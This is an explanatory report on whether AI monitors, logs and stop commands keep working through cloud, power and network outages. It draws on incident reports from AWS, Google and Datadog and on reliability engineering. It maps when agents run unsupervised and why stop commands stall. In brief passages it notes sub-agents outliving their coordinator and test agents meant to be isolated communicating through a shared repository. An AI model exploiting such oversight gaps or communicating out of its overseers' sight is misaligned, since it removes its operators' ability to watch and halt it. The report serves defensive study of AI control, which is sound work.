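# Do AI Oversight and Shutdown Mechanisms Survive Infrastructure Outages?

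## What AI oversight is made of and what it depends on

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement. An AI model works out the next step, and an ordinary computer program around it has access to tools (files, web browsers, databases, other companies' services), so the system can act as well as write. AI oversight is everything people use to watch, check, record and stop such a system: filters, approval steps, monitors, logs, human reviewers, and the commands, permissions and switches that end its work. All of this runs on electricity, networks and computers, which sometimes fail. A failure can stop the AI too, but it can also leave the AI running when people can no longer watch or stop it.

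Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly, for governance and review after the fact, and use "control" for measures that act before or during operation. This distinction helps in judging whether a safeguard can prevent a harm or only discover it. The broad sense is more useful for studying outages, because a filter that blocks an action and a log that is reviewed later may sit on the same servers, so one outage could disable both.

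The failures considered here are accidents, such as power cuts, broken network links and faulty software updates. An AI that resists being stopped is a separate problem with its own literature, though its resistance would be harder to see during an outage.

### From a model's output to its effect

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to remove duplicate customer accounts, and the agent is about to delete four hundred records. Its program, which runs on a server the retailer rents, sends the model a description of the task and the results so far. The request travels over the internet to the model provider's servers, where the first filter screens it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes one example, the classifiers that screen traffic to the company's released models.

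The model's answer is text requesting a deletion, and no record has been deleted yet. The legal scholar Oren Perez emphasizes this step in *The Law of Stop* (2026). A model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more", and the sending depends on the program that holds the email account. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever text the model produces.

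Before acting, the program may hold a request until a person approves it. *AgentStripes* (2026), a checklist for grading agents, gives a high severity rating to the rule that actions with real-world effects must wait for approval or be limited in some other way that keeps a mistake from doing serious harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the public documentation of 30 prominent agents, found that practice varies. Command-line agents require confirmation before they edit files or run commands, while browser agents require it only for risky steps such as logging in or paying. On six business platforms, an incoming email or a database change can trigger an agent that then works with no person involved.

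If the deletion goes ahead, the program presents the database with a credential, a digital key issued by an identity provider, the service that checks who a person or program is. The database accepts the credential and removes the records, and both the database and the identity provider write log entries. A monitor (software that looks for suspicious behaviour) reads those entries, either as they arrive or later. Monitors for AI companies' internal agents often read them later. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes separate AI models that read transcripts after the agents have acted and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers. OpenAI's monitor runs on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and starts work when a session ends, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

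*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) separates retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. It argues that retrospective oversight is not enough on its own where an agent's irreversible actions, such as changes to a live database, would leave an unacceptable risk. If an agent has deleted four hundred records, a later review may come too late. A review delayed by an outage can still be done when the power returns, provided the logs survived, but a live check missed during the outage can't be done afterwards.

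*AgentStripes* requires that a person be able to halt the agent quickly and that halting end the work in progress. Of the 30 agents in the *Index*, 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them, and four that run autonomously have none. Some business platforms let operators only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Twelve of the 30 either don't provide usage monitoring or only notify users when they hit a limit. These figures are based on what companies publish, so undocumented ways to stop an agent may well exist, but an operator looking for one during an outage has only the documentation to go by.

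### What each part needs

Most of these parts run in a public cloud, where companies rent computing from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The provider divides its cloud into regions, which are separate geographical areas. Each region contains availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power and networking. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, the zones in a region are up to 60 miles apart, so that one flood or power failure should not reach two of them.

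Cloud services also divide into a control plane, which creates, changes and deletes resources, and a data plane, which does the service's ongoing work. A hotel with electronic key cards has a similar split. The front desk, which issues and cancels cards, is the control plane, and the locks on the doors are the data plane. If the desk's computer breaks down, guests can still get into their rooms, but nobody can cancel a card.

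AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains that control planes fail more often than data planes because they have more components. To launch one rented machine, the control plane has to find a physical host with room, attach networking, prepare storage, generate credentials and apply security rules. AWS therefore designs its systems so that a running machine doesn't need the control plane to stay running, or even to start again after a reboot, as its *Static stability* describes.

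The table gives the usual needs of each part of oversight in a cloud deployment. Particular set-ups differ.

| Part | Power | Network | Cloud region | Control plane | Identity provider | Model service | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the model's input and output | Yes | Yes | Model provider's | Not once running | Rarely | If the filter is a model | No |
| Approval step | Yes | Yes | Agent's | No | To sign the approver in | No | Yes |
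| Live monitor | Yes | Yes | Monitor's | Not once running | Yes | If the monitor is a model | To answer alerts |
| Log | Yes | Yes | Log store's | Not once set up | Yes | No | Only to read it |
| Review after the fact | Yes | Yes | Log store's and monitor's | Sometimes, to start review jobs | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Stop command to the cloud | Yes | Yes | Agent's | Yes | Yes | No | Unless automated |
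| Revoking a permission | Yes | Yes | Identity provider's | Yes, the identity provider's | Yes | No | Unless automated |
| Manual power switch | No | No | No | No | Perhaps, for the door | No | Yes, on site |

The control-plane column is the awkward one. The parts that watch an agent need little from the control plane once they are running, whereas a stop command needs it at the very moment of use. So the command travels through the half of the cloud that fails more often, to reach a machine whose design keeps it going when that half fails. For a shop that wants its website up, this is exactly right. For somebody trying to halt an agent it is a nuisance. (Logging in to the machine and shutting it down from inside avoids the control plane, if the network and the login still work.)

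Oversight can also depend on the same systems as the agent it oversees. In a typical business deployment, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the platform that runs the agent also contains its approval gates, rate limits and audit trails. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) divide an AI system into eleven layers, with hardware and power at the bottom and monitoring near the top. They expect failures to spread upward more often than downward, because the upper layers depend on the lower ones, and they list mapping such dependencies as an open research problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) identifies a related problem, which is how to build monitors whose failures are independent of the agent's. That is hard when the monitor is also an AI model. Most of the agents in the *Index* whose makers do not train their own models rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini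 families, so an agent and its monitor can easily depend on the same company.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent, but found no stop in roughly four-fifths of 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. The "deployer" in the table is the company that puts the agent to use.

| Place | Who typically controls it | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|
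| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry, switch tools or find another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The model, still available to other callers; the program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program, with tool calls already issued |
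| Computing hardware | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects already produced elsewhere, and possibly corrupted logs |

A halt at any of the six places does not recall a message, reverse a payment or restore a changed record. Perez does not treat the list as complete. In a July 2026 test, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared software repository, and that channel was another place to intervene.

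An agent can start other agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that these sub-agents may stay active after the agent coordinating them has stopped. It recommends a shutdown signal that passes down to the sub-agents and a time limit after which an orphaned agent shuts itself down. The time limit is better in an outage because it can work without a connection, which the signal needs.

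An outage can be thought of as an unplanned halt at one of Perez's six places, and it leaves the same parts of the system running as a deliberate halt there would. If the model provider's servers go down, the retailer's program may still carry out a batch of deletions it received a second earlier. The program and the model ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms, so one often fails without the other. A thorough stop, however, may require action at several places at once, which means reaching several companies at the same time.

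### What happens when a part fails

Designers of a check have to decide in advance what happens to pending actions if it breaks down. A fail-open check lets them go ahead unchecked, while a fail-closed check holds them. A car-park barrier that stays up in a power cut is fail-open, and one that stays down is fail-closed. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, includes failing closed among the proper responses when an agent lacks authority or its audit evidence is incomplete, along with escalating the case and narrowing the action.

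Two further terms describe how the whole system responds to a failure. A fail-safe system automatically moves to a state its designers chose as harmless, often a stop. For example, a gas boiler shuts its valve when the flame goes out. A fail-operational system, such as an airliner's flight controls, keeps working because stopping would itself be dangerous or costly.

A system can fail closed without failing safe. Perez compares this to a chemical plant. In a common design, loss of power or of a signal drives the process towards a safe state, but the shutdown has to follow a planned sequence because an abrupt one can set off a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Blocking an agent usually has milder consequences, but if the retailer's agent is blocked halfway through merging accounts, some customers may be left with incomplete accounts.

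### Four states

An AI and its oversight can each be up or down. When both are up, operation is normal. When the AI is down and its oversight is up, people can see what happened and the AI is causing no new problems, but losing the service is itself a harm. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have to provide a minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. This harm is also a reason against shutting an AI down as a precaution. The more people depend on the AI, the stronger the reasons to keep it running through a fault, including a fault in its oversight.

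When both the AI and its oversight are down, the public loses the same service as when only the AI is down, but the operator knows less. Instructions issued before the outage may still be taking effect. The order of recovery also matters, because an agent that comes back before its monitor enters the remaining state, in which the AI is up and oversight is down.

That state, unsupervised running, matters most to the question of whether oversight survives an outage. The agent keeps acting at machine speed, and people either cannot see what it is doing or can see it but cannot stop it. In the other states, somebody can step in or the AI has stopped issuing new instructions. The likelihood of unsupervised running cannot be calculated by multiplying the separate failure rates, because the parts share causes of failure. It can also go unnoticed, because a dashboard with no alerts looks the same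 on a quiet day as when alerts have stopped arriving. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) lists "silent failure", in which monitoring stops without notice, among the typical ways monitoring fails.

A safeguard can be missing without an outage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a period when a model kept answering without those filters. Anthropic later ran another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers deliberately provoked the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because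 most of the conversations were short. But an agent with access to a database can do more in the same time. Anthropic could also check only because the transcripts still existed, and they might not survive an outage that takes down the log store along with the filter.

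## Shared causes of failure and redundancy across regions

The usual remedy for an unreliable monitor is to add a second one. Suppose each is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If they fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 32 seconds a year (0.1% of 0.1%). This calculation doesn't account for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components that people had expected to fail separately. Nuclear and process engineers have a simple way to include them.

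### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model sets aside a share of each component's failures, written β, for causes that take out its twin as well. The remaining 1 − β strike one component at a time. If each of two monitors is down a fraction q of the time, then both are down for about

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

of the time. The first term is the downtime from shared causes, and the second is the chance overlap of two unrelated failures. With q at 0.1% and β at 10%, the first term gives almost 53 minutes a year and the second about 26 seconds. So the pair is down together for roughly a hundred times as long as the independent estimate suggested.

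A third monitor of the same kind hardly helps, because in this model a shared cause takes out all three. It can only reduce the 26 seconds of joint downtime that come from independent failures. Making each monitor ten times more reliable would cut the joint downtime of two fully independent monitors a hundredfold, but with β at 10% it cuts it only about tenfold.

The 53 minutes is an average over many years. If each monitor fails once a year for nearly nine hours, a β of 10% means that roughly once every ten years both monitors are down together for nearly nine hours. The formula also assumes that shared failures last no longer than others. This is optimistic, because repairs tend to be slow when a crew has to restore everything at once.

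### Where estimates of beta come from

For a long time, the β values used in the oil and gas industry came mostly from expert judgement and from nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) instead reviewed some 12,000 maintenance records from six installations and, with help from operating staff, sorted the failures into independent and shared. They estimated β from dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed, which come to light in a test or when somebody needs the equipment.

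Their values of β range from 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's own handbook. For emergency shutdown valves, they found 12%, compared with the handbook's 5%. For gas and fire detectors, the oil platform equipment most similar to a monitor, they found 15%, compared with 7%. If β were 15%, the two monitors above would be down at the same time for about 79 minutes a year.

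Individual installations differed widely from the averages. Some had no shared failures in certain equipment groups, while others had a great many. Beta therefore depends on the site and its maintenance habits as much as on the device, so a company can't simply copy it from a handbook.

Nuclear plants have better records and lower values. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the alpha factor, a more detailed measure than β, which gives the probability that a failure disables exactly two, three or more components of a group. For one class of motor-driven pumps, the probability that a failure disables both of a pair is about 1.1%. When the cause is environmental, such as heat, smoke or debris, it is 3.5%. The US database holds 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020. This decline is good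 for the plants, but it makes the parameters harder to estimate.

If β is between 1% and 20%, both monitors are down at the same time for about 6 minutes to 1 hour 45 minutes a year. None of these values comes from software monitors, let alone AI ones, so any β for two monitors in the cloud is close to guesswork. But a company that multiplies the failure rates is assuming β is zero, which is a poor guess.

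Ma and colleagues add a useful distinction for digital control systems. Sometimes redundant copies of the same software fail together, and sometimes one digital system fails and brings down many pieces of equipment that depend on it. They argue that analysts should write the second kind of dependency into the model explicitly. Applied to AI oversight, this means that if two monitors rent machines in the same cloud region, the region belongs on the diagram as a single point of failure. Beta is for the connections nobody knew to draw. (It also covers only outages. Two AI monitors can both be working and still miss the same thing.)

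### How long the AI runs unsupervised

Joint downtime isn't quite the quantity that matters for AI oversight, since hours when the AI is down too don't count as unsupervised running. Hence:

unsupervised running = time oversight is down − time oversight and the AI are down together

The hours in the table are invented to show how the formula behaves, and they describe no actual deployment.

| Arrangement | Oversight down per year | AI down at the same time | Unsupervised running |
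|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the AI's own cloud | 10 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Monitor in a separate cloud | 6 hours | Almost none | About 6 hours |
| Monitor in one region, AI spread over several | 10 hours | None | 10 hours |

The separate monitor is more reliable than the shared one, but it leaves the AI running unsupervised for three times as long. This is because the shared monitor mostly fails when the AI is down too, while the separate one fails when the AI is working normally. The result complicates the standard advice to keep a monitor apart from the system it monitors.

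A separate monitor helps if the AI stops when it loses its monitor. With either a shared or a separate monitor, the AI then runs unsupervised only for as long as it takes to detect the loss and halt. These stops add two hours of downtime a year with the shared monitor and six with the separate one. But the separate monitor keeps working through the eight hours in which the AI's own cloud is failing, when somebody will want to know which of the AI's earlier instructions are still taking effect.

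Independence also helps if the company runs both monitors, because one may still work when the other fails. The shared monitor is down for two hours a year while the AI is up. If the separate monitor fails independently, it would be down for about five seconds of that time on average. If a tenth of its six hours of downtime has a cause in common with those two hours, the overlap is 36 minutes. So β matters again, and the benefit of a second monitor depends mostly on which causes of failure the two share.

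The last row of the table concerns a different kind of redundancy. Companies spread an AI's computing over several regions so that the service survives the loss of one. If they leave the monitor where it was, its ten hours of downtime stay the same, but the AI now works through all of them, and unsupervised running goes from two hours to ten. Making the AI more robust has made its oversight worse, although nobody touched the oversight. (Spreading also gives a deliberate stop more places to reach.)

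In a real case at the opposite extreme, a configuration change on 27 February 2026 disrupted a safety-filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models, according to Google Cloud (2026). For just under two hours, many customer requests returned errors. For those requests, the model was unavailable along with the filter, so the failures inconvenienced customers but did not let the model run unsupervised.

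### Two outages that crossed regions

Many companies hope to push β towards zero by spreading their systems over several regions or cloud providers. Datadog ran its monitoring product in regions on three clouds, with no direct connections between regions and no shared control plane. On 8 March 2023, five of those regions failed within the same hour.

Lê-Quôc explains in *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) that the failure was caused by an automatic security update to systemd, a basic component of the Linux operating system. The update restarted the part of systemd that manages network settings, which then deleted routing rules that other software had added. As a result, more than 60% of the company's machines lost their network connection, according to Bernaille's *2023-03-08 incident* (2023).

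Customers could not reach the platform, and their monitors stopped sending alerts. The first major service came back after more than ten and a half hours, and the last after nearly 27. At an allowance of 53 minutes of downtime a year, ten and a half hours would use up about twelve years' worth. A customer with one monitor in each of two affected regions, on different clouds, could have lost both.

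Datadog released its own changes in stages, starting with experimental clusters, then test systems, then one availability zone of the smallest region, and so on outwards, with a wait of a week to a month between steps. The update that caused the outage came through the operating system's own automatic update channel, which was on by default and set to install updates between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC everywhere. Datadog didn't rely on this channel but had never switched it off, because it had caused no trouble in years of use. Ordinary testing would also have missed the fault, since it didn't appear on new or rebooted machines. The engineers took until 11:36, more than five hours, to identify the trigger, according to Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023).

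Using three clouds affected only what happened after the machines lost their network connections. On Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, the disconnected machines kept running. AWS's automatic checks marked them as unhealthy and replaced them, which destroyed the data on their local disks. By 08:00, AWS had replaced about 60% of the machines in one region. An AI agent on a machine that keeps running without a network cannot reach remote tools, but it can continue any work stored on the machine, unobserved. If the cloud replaces the machine, the agent stops and any log stored only on that disk is lost. Datadog could still restart its disconnected machines through the clouds' own control planes, which the update had not affected.

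Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in a control plane system called Service Control, which checks that each request to a Google Cloud service is authorised and within its quota. Google's incident report, republished by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the failure to a feature that engineers had added on 29 May. They rolled it out region by region, but this did not expose the fault because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. On 12 June, such a policy arrived with some fields left blank by mistake. Because quotas are global, Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

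Google's engineers identified the root cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within forty. Recovery in the largest regions took up to two hours and forty minutes because so many restarting tasks overloaded the database they all needed. Google's status page was also down, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, which also failed, "leaving them without a signal of the incident". If such a customer had an AI agent running on another provider's machines, the agent may well have kept running.

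Some of Google's own AI services had problems at the same time. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a copy of Google's status updates, shows that hours later, after most products had recovered, some models on Google's AI platform were still returning errors, and the tool customers use to check the health of their services still had delays.

Both companies released their own software in stages, region by region. At Datadog, the damage came through an update channel outside that process, and at Google it came through data, which the process didn't cover. Separate regions don't protect against a change that reaches all of them at once, though neither case shows that regions are useless.

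### Failures that stay in one place

Many failures stay within one region. AWS lists 18 public summaries of its major outages since 2011, and 17 of the titles name a single region. Eleven of those name the US-East region in northern Virginia, which is a reason to be cautious about putting a monitor there alongside the AI. However, a title only shows where an outage began. Earlier software failures at AWS caused disruption around the world, as Chan notes in *Iran’s revenge* (2026), an Associated Press report on a very different kind of outage.

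At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS confirmed the strikes, which damaged the buildings, cut the power and in some cases led to water damage from firefighting. At one site, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department shut off both the power supply and the generators, so the site could not fall back on its own power.

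The strikes took out two of the three availability zones in the UAE region and impaired one in the Bahrain region, as Christian reports in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026). Companies commonly plan for the loss of one zone, and those plans failed. Companies that used the Bahrain region as a backup for the UAE also had trouble, because the same war affected both regions. Later that month, nearby drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

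Chan describes the disruption from the strikes as localized and limited, while Christian describes it as regional and global. The companies that Christian names as affected are banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company in the Gulf, which fits Chan's description better. A monitor in Frankfurt would probably have been unaffected. Enough distance therefore did protect against the strikes, although it had not protected against Datadog's update.

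AWS told customers to move their work to other regions. Any AI system moved in a hurry needs its monitors, logs and stop controls moved with it. Otherwise, it becomes the case in the last row of the table. Some customers could not lawfully move because data residency rules required their data to stay in the country. Customers also had to decide with little information. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure, and it named drone strikes nearly 36 hours after first reporting a disruption, according to The Stack.

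### Backup power with a shared weakness

Even a local failure can disable several backups at the same site. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard outside the Forsmark-1 nuclear reactor in Sweden sent a voltage surge into the plant. Forsmark-1 had four separate divisions of safety equipment, each with a battery-backed supply and a diesel generator. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011), the surge knocked out the battery-backed supplies in two divisions. All four diesels then started, but the two in those divisions could not connect because they needed the battery-backed supplies to do so.

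It also disabled part of the control room. The reactor shut down automatically, and the two remaining divisions provided more than enough cooling. But many instruments lost power, and the staff "had difficulties in supervising the plant properly", according to an official rating text that the Laka Foundation keeps. They restored power to the two failed divisions after 22 minutes, but needed 45 to confirm that the automatic shutdown had worked and the reactor was in a safe, stable state.

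The plant's safety analysis had covered a loss of outside power together with the failure of one division, but not of two. The core had been in no difficulty, but the event was rated above the lowest level of the international scale because of the common-cause failure.

Twenty years later, a Google data centre near London lost power in a similar way. According to Google Cloud's account of 20 October 2026, the building had two grid supplies, batteries that could last about five minutes, and generators managed by two controllers, one active and one on standby. Engineers had disconnected the second grid supply for repairs when a cable fault cut the first. Both controllers ran identical logic and used the same sensors, which were on the grid side of the second supply's disconnected breaker. The sensors measured normal voltage there even though no grid power was reaching the building, so neither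 controller started the generators.

On-site staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the same false reading blocked that too. The batteries ran out before staff could switch the building to a third supply. The disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes. The site had a second controller in case one broke, but this gave no protection against a mistake in the logic.

Only one zone lost power, but customers in the region's other two zones also had trouble. Those zones received a surge of work from the failed zone, and some customers who tried to switch over found no spare capacity. Parts of the regional control plane had also relied on components in the failed zone. One database product began some of its automatic switchovers as much as 95 minutes late because notice of the zone's failure was delayed. A backup monitor in a neighboring zone faces all of these problems while other customers'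 backups are also starting up.

### Separation, diversity and staggered changes

Engineers have three main remedies, and each of these outages tested at least one of them.

Separation means putting components in different places, on different power supplies and networks. It protects against fires, floods and cable faults, and greater distance protects better, as the Gulf strikes showed. It does little against software faults. It can also be incomplete without anyone knowing, as in London, where the zones were physically separate but the control plane spanned them. After Forsmark, the plant's owners chose a narrower kind of separation. The European Nuclear Society lists an assured power supply for the diesel generators among the main improvements, along with a correction to the control-room indications that had gone wrong when the power failed.

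Diversity means using components of different makes or designs, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. It only helps if the components differ in the layer that has the flaw. Datadog used three different clouds, but more than 90% of its machines ran the same version of Ubuntu Linux. The few that happened to run the previous version were unaffected, because the restart didn't change their routing rules.

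A second monitor can be worth having even if it is not very reliable, as long as its failures are unrelated to the first's. If one monitor is down 0.1% of the time and an unrelated one is down 0.3% of the time, both are down at once for about a minute and a half a year. Two monitors that are each down 0.1% of the time, with a β of 10%, are both down for 53 minutes a year. But monitors from different vendors may run on the same operating system and in the same cloud, and a buyer has little chance of finding out how much they share. Using different systems also takes more money and expertise, because staff have to maintain and repair both. Datadog's engineers had to work out a different recovery for each cloud while everything was down.

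Redundancy can weaken over time. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warned that nuclear plants had been replacing sturdy motor-driven power supplies with solid-state units, and old relays with microprocessors that are more sensitive to poor-quality power. Each replacement may be sensible, but if every redundant division gets the same new part, they all get the same weakness.

Staggering changes, which means updating one place, waiting, and then updating the next, is probably the easiest remedy for the kind of failure that crosses regions. With two monitors, it can just mean never updating both in the same week. Datadog switched off the stray update channel and checked for others like it, and Google undertook to spread global data gradually, with time to catch errors. But staging only catches faults that appear during the wait, and Google's had stayed dormant for two weeks. Staging also delays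 security patches, and a region that waits months for a patch is exposed for months. Worse, an order to withdraw a dangerous agent's permissions should reach every region in seconds, as Google's faulty policy did. A company that wants a fast global stop has to keep a fast global channel and accept that it can also spread mistakes.

Google also plans to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through when its checks fail. This is reasonable for quotas on ordinary customers, since a few hours of excess use is better than a worldwide outage. But if a check that holds back an AI agent's deletions failed open, the agent would run unsupervised during a cloud outage.

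Xing and Lin suggest adjusting redundancy to circumstances, with more checks when risk is high and fewer when risk is low or energy is short. Adding checks when risk is high is sensible, but cutting them when energy is short could go badly wrong in a power emergency, when the remaining monitors matter most. A designer would therefore want risk to take priority over saving energy.

These remedies need testing at the scale of a real failure. Datadog regularly broke parts of its own system on purpose to see how the rest would perform, but never close to 60% of its machines. Google has since run full tests in which the London generators had to carry the building's entire load, and its staff there now practise the emergency procedure twice a shift. Tests also carry some risk. The second grid supply in London was disconnected that morning because a routine generator test six days earlier had revealed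 something that needed repair.

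## Stop commands sent through the cloud control plane

A working monitor is of limited use if nobody can act on its warnings. Suppose the retailer's agent runs on a server rented from AWS and starts deleting the wrong accounts, so an operator decides to shut the server down. The command has to pass through several systems before the server stops, and any of them can fail.

### From sign-in to a stopped machine

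The operator signs in to AWS's console, a website for managing rented machines, or uses a command-line program that already holds a credential. Either way, AWS receives a request naming the machine, which it calls an "instance", and checks whether the operator has permission to stop it. Operators can rehearse this check with a "dry run" option, which, according to AWS's *StopInstances*, reports whether they have permission without stopping anything.

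The control plane then changes the instance's status from "running" to "stopping" and passes the order to the physical server, or host. According to AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works*, the order arrives as a "button press event", similar to pressing the power button on a desktop computer. The instance's operating system closes its programs and shuts down.

Meanwhile, the operator has received a reply with the status "stopping", which confirms only that AWS has accepted the order, so the operator has to check again to find out whether the machine has stopped. Stopping can take longer on the machines that run AI models, because instances with Nvidia GPUs need extra clean-up, according to an AWS support article. AWS says a hardware fault or an unfinished shutdown script can also leave an instance stuck in "stopping". The operator therefore sees the same status during GPU clean-up,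 when the agent may already be gone, as when a script is unfinished and some of the instance's software is still running.

An operator can force a stuck instance to stop, but AWS still tries a normal shutdown first and cuts the instance off only after a time limit. Since July 2025, customers have also been able to skip the operating system's shutdown, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown* (2025). AWS added this option to speed up recovery for customers who keep copies of their data elsewhere. It is also the closest thing to an emergency stop, but it risks corrupting data. AWS's *Methods for stopping an instance* warns that, in rare cases, writes to disks or other shared resources can occur even after a forced stop.

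### Static stability

All of this assumes a working control plane, but machines already running on AWS can keep running without one. AWS calls this property static stability. *Static stability using Availability Zones* explains that when a dependency fails, a statically stable system keeps doing what it was already doing, though it may not receive updates about anything added, changed or deleted since. For example, each host keeps its own copy of the information it needs to route its instances' network traffic.

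This suits most customers. AWS also advises them to run spare machines in advance, so that they don't have to launch any in an emergency. A service spread over three availability zones would run 50% more capacity than it needs, and could then lose a zone without anyone having to intervene.

But a stop command is an update, and a statically stable machine keeps running without updates. AWS notes that during a control plane failure a host may also miss new security group rules (AWS's firewall settings), so an operator who can't stop an instance may not be able to use AWS's firewall to cut off its network either. If the retailer has followed the advice about spare machines, it may also have 50% more agents to stop.

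AWS shouldn't make its machines stop whenever they lose the control plane, because every control plane failure would then shut down everything in the region, including any hospital and bank systems there. A company running an agent can judge whether its machines are safer off, but a cloud provider can't judge this for all its customers, so the company is mostly responsible for arranging a stop that survives these failures.

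### The same problem in Kubernetes

Many companies use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs software across a group of machines called a cluster. The software runs in units called pods, and each machine, or node, has a program called the kubelet that starts and stops them. The kubelet gets its instructions from the API server, the part of the Kubernetes control plane that accepts commands. To stop an agent, an operator deletes its pod. The API server marks the pod for deletion and removes the pod's name from the records only after the kubelet has shut it down.

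If a node loses contact with the control plane, its pods keep running and nobody can change them until the connection returns, according to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*. Each node's kubelet regularly renews a record called a lease. After 40 seconds without a renewal, the control plane marks the node as unhealthy. If less than 55% of a zone's nodes are unreachable, the control plane waits another five minutes, marks their pods as "Terminating" and starts replacements on healthy nodes, while the original pods keep running. An extra copy of a website rarely does harm, but two copies of the retailer's agent could now be working through the same list of accounts, with nobody able to command one of them.

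If 55% or more of the nodes are unreachable, AWS's version of Kubernetes cancels the replacements in all but the smallest clusters. The pods' status then doesn't change, although the nodes show as "Not Ready".

An operator who forces the deletion of a pod stuck in "Terminating" makes the confusion worse. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* warns that a forced deletion removes the pod's name from the records without waiting for confirmation that the pod has stopped. Kubernetes may then give the same name to a new pod while the old one is still running. It recommends forcing a deletion only if the operator knows that the old pod will never contact the other pods again, which is hard to know during an outage.

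### AWS, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, much of AWS's control plane in northern Virginia failed while customers' existing machines stayed healthy. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DNS, the system that turns names, such as web addresses, into servers' numerical addresses. Many of AWS's own services store data in a database called DynamoDB, which they find through DNS.

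A program called the DNS Planner writes plans that list which servers should receive DynamoDB's traffic, and programs called DNS Enactors apply them. Three Enactors run independently, each in a different availability zone, so that the system still works if one fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

While one unusually slow Enactor worked through its list that night, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied the newest plan and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then reached the entry for DynamoDB in northern Virginia and overwrote the new plan with its much older one. Its check had been correct when it started but was now out of date. The second Enactor then deleted the older plan while it was in use, which left the entry with no addresses and the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.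 Engineers had to repair them by hand. There were three Enactors for reliability, but the fault could occur only with at least two running.

New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers had found the cause by 12:38 am and restored the DNS records by 2:25 am, but by then the problem had spread to the part of the control plane that manages AWS's hosts.

A management program holds a lease on each host and keeps it by checking in every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so they failed and leases began to expire. When a lease expires, the host's instances keep running, whereas a lease designed to halt an AI would stop it. But no instance on the host can change state until the host has a new lease.

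After DynamoDB recovered, the management program tried to renew leases across a very large number of hosts. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 am, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the management system, and by 5:28 am every host had a lease again.

AWS describes the effect on launching instances in detail but doesn't report how many stop commands failed. The middle column of the table gives AWS's account, and the last column is inference.

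| Pacific time | What AWS reports | What follows for a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB unreachable, more errors on requests to manage instances, leases starting to expire | It works only if the request gets through and the host still has its lease |
| 11:51 pm to 1:25 am | Many console sign-ins fail | Operators who aren't signed in may be unable to send it |
| 2:25 am | DynamoDB back, lease renewals jammed | It still can't take effect on a host without a lease |
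| 5:28 am | All hosts have leases, requests still limited | It should work, perhaps after several tries |
| 7:04 am | Failed health checks lead to the termination of instances behind another AWS service | Terminations work, including unwanted ones |
| 1:50 pm | Instance management back to normal | It works normally |

A stop command could therefore have been stuck for up to about five hours and forty minutes. Most hosts probably lost their leases after 11:48 pm, since the leases expired gradually. AWS mentions instances that had been terminated during the event, so some shutdowns did get through. An operator trying to stop a particular agent would have had no good way of knowing whether its host still had a lease.

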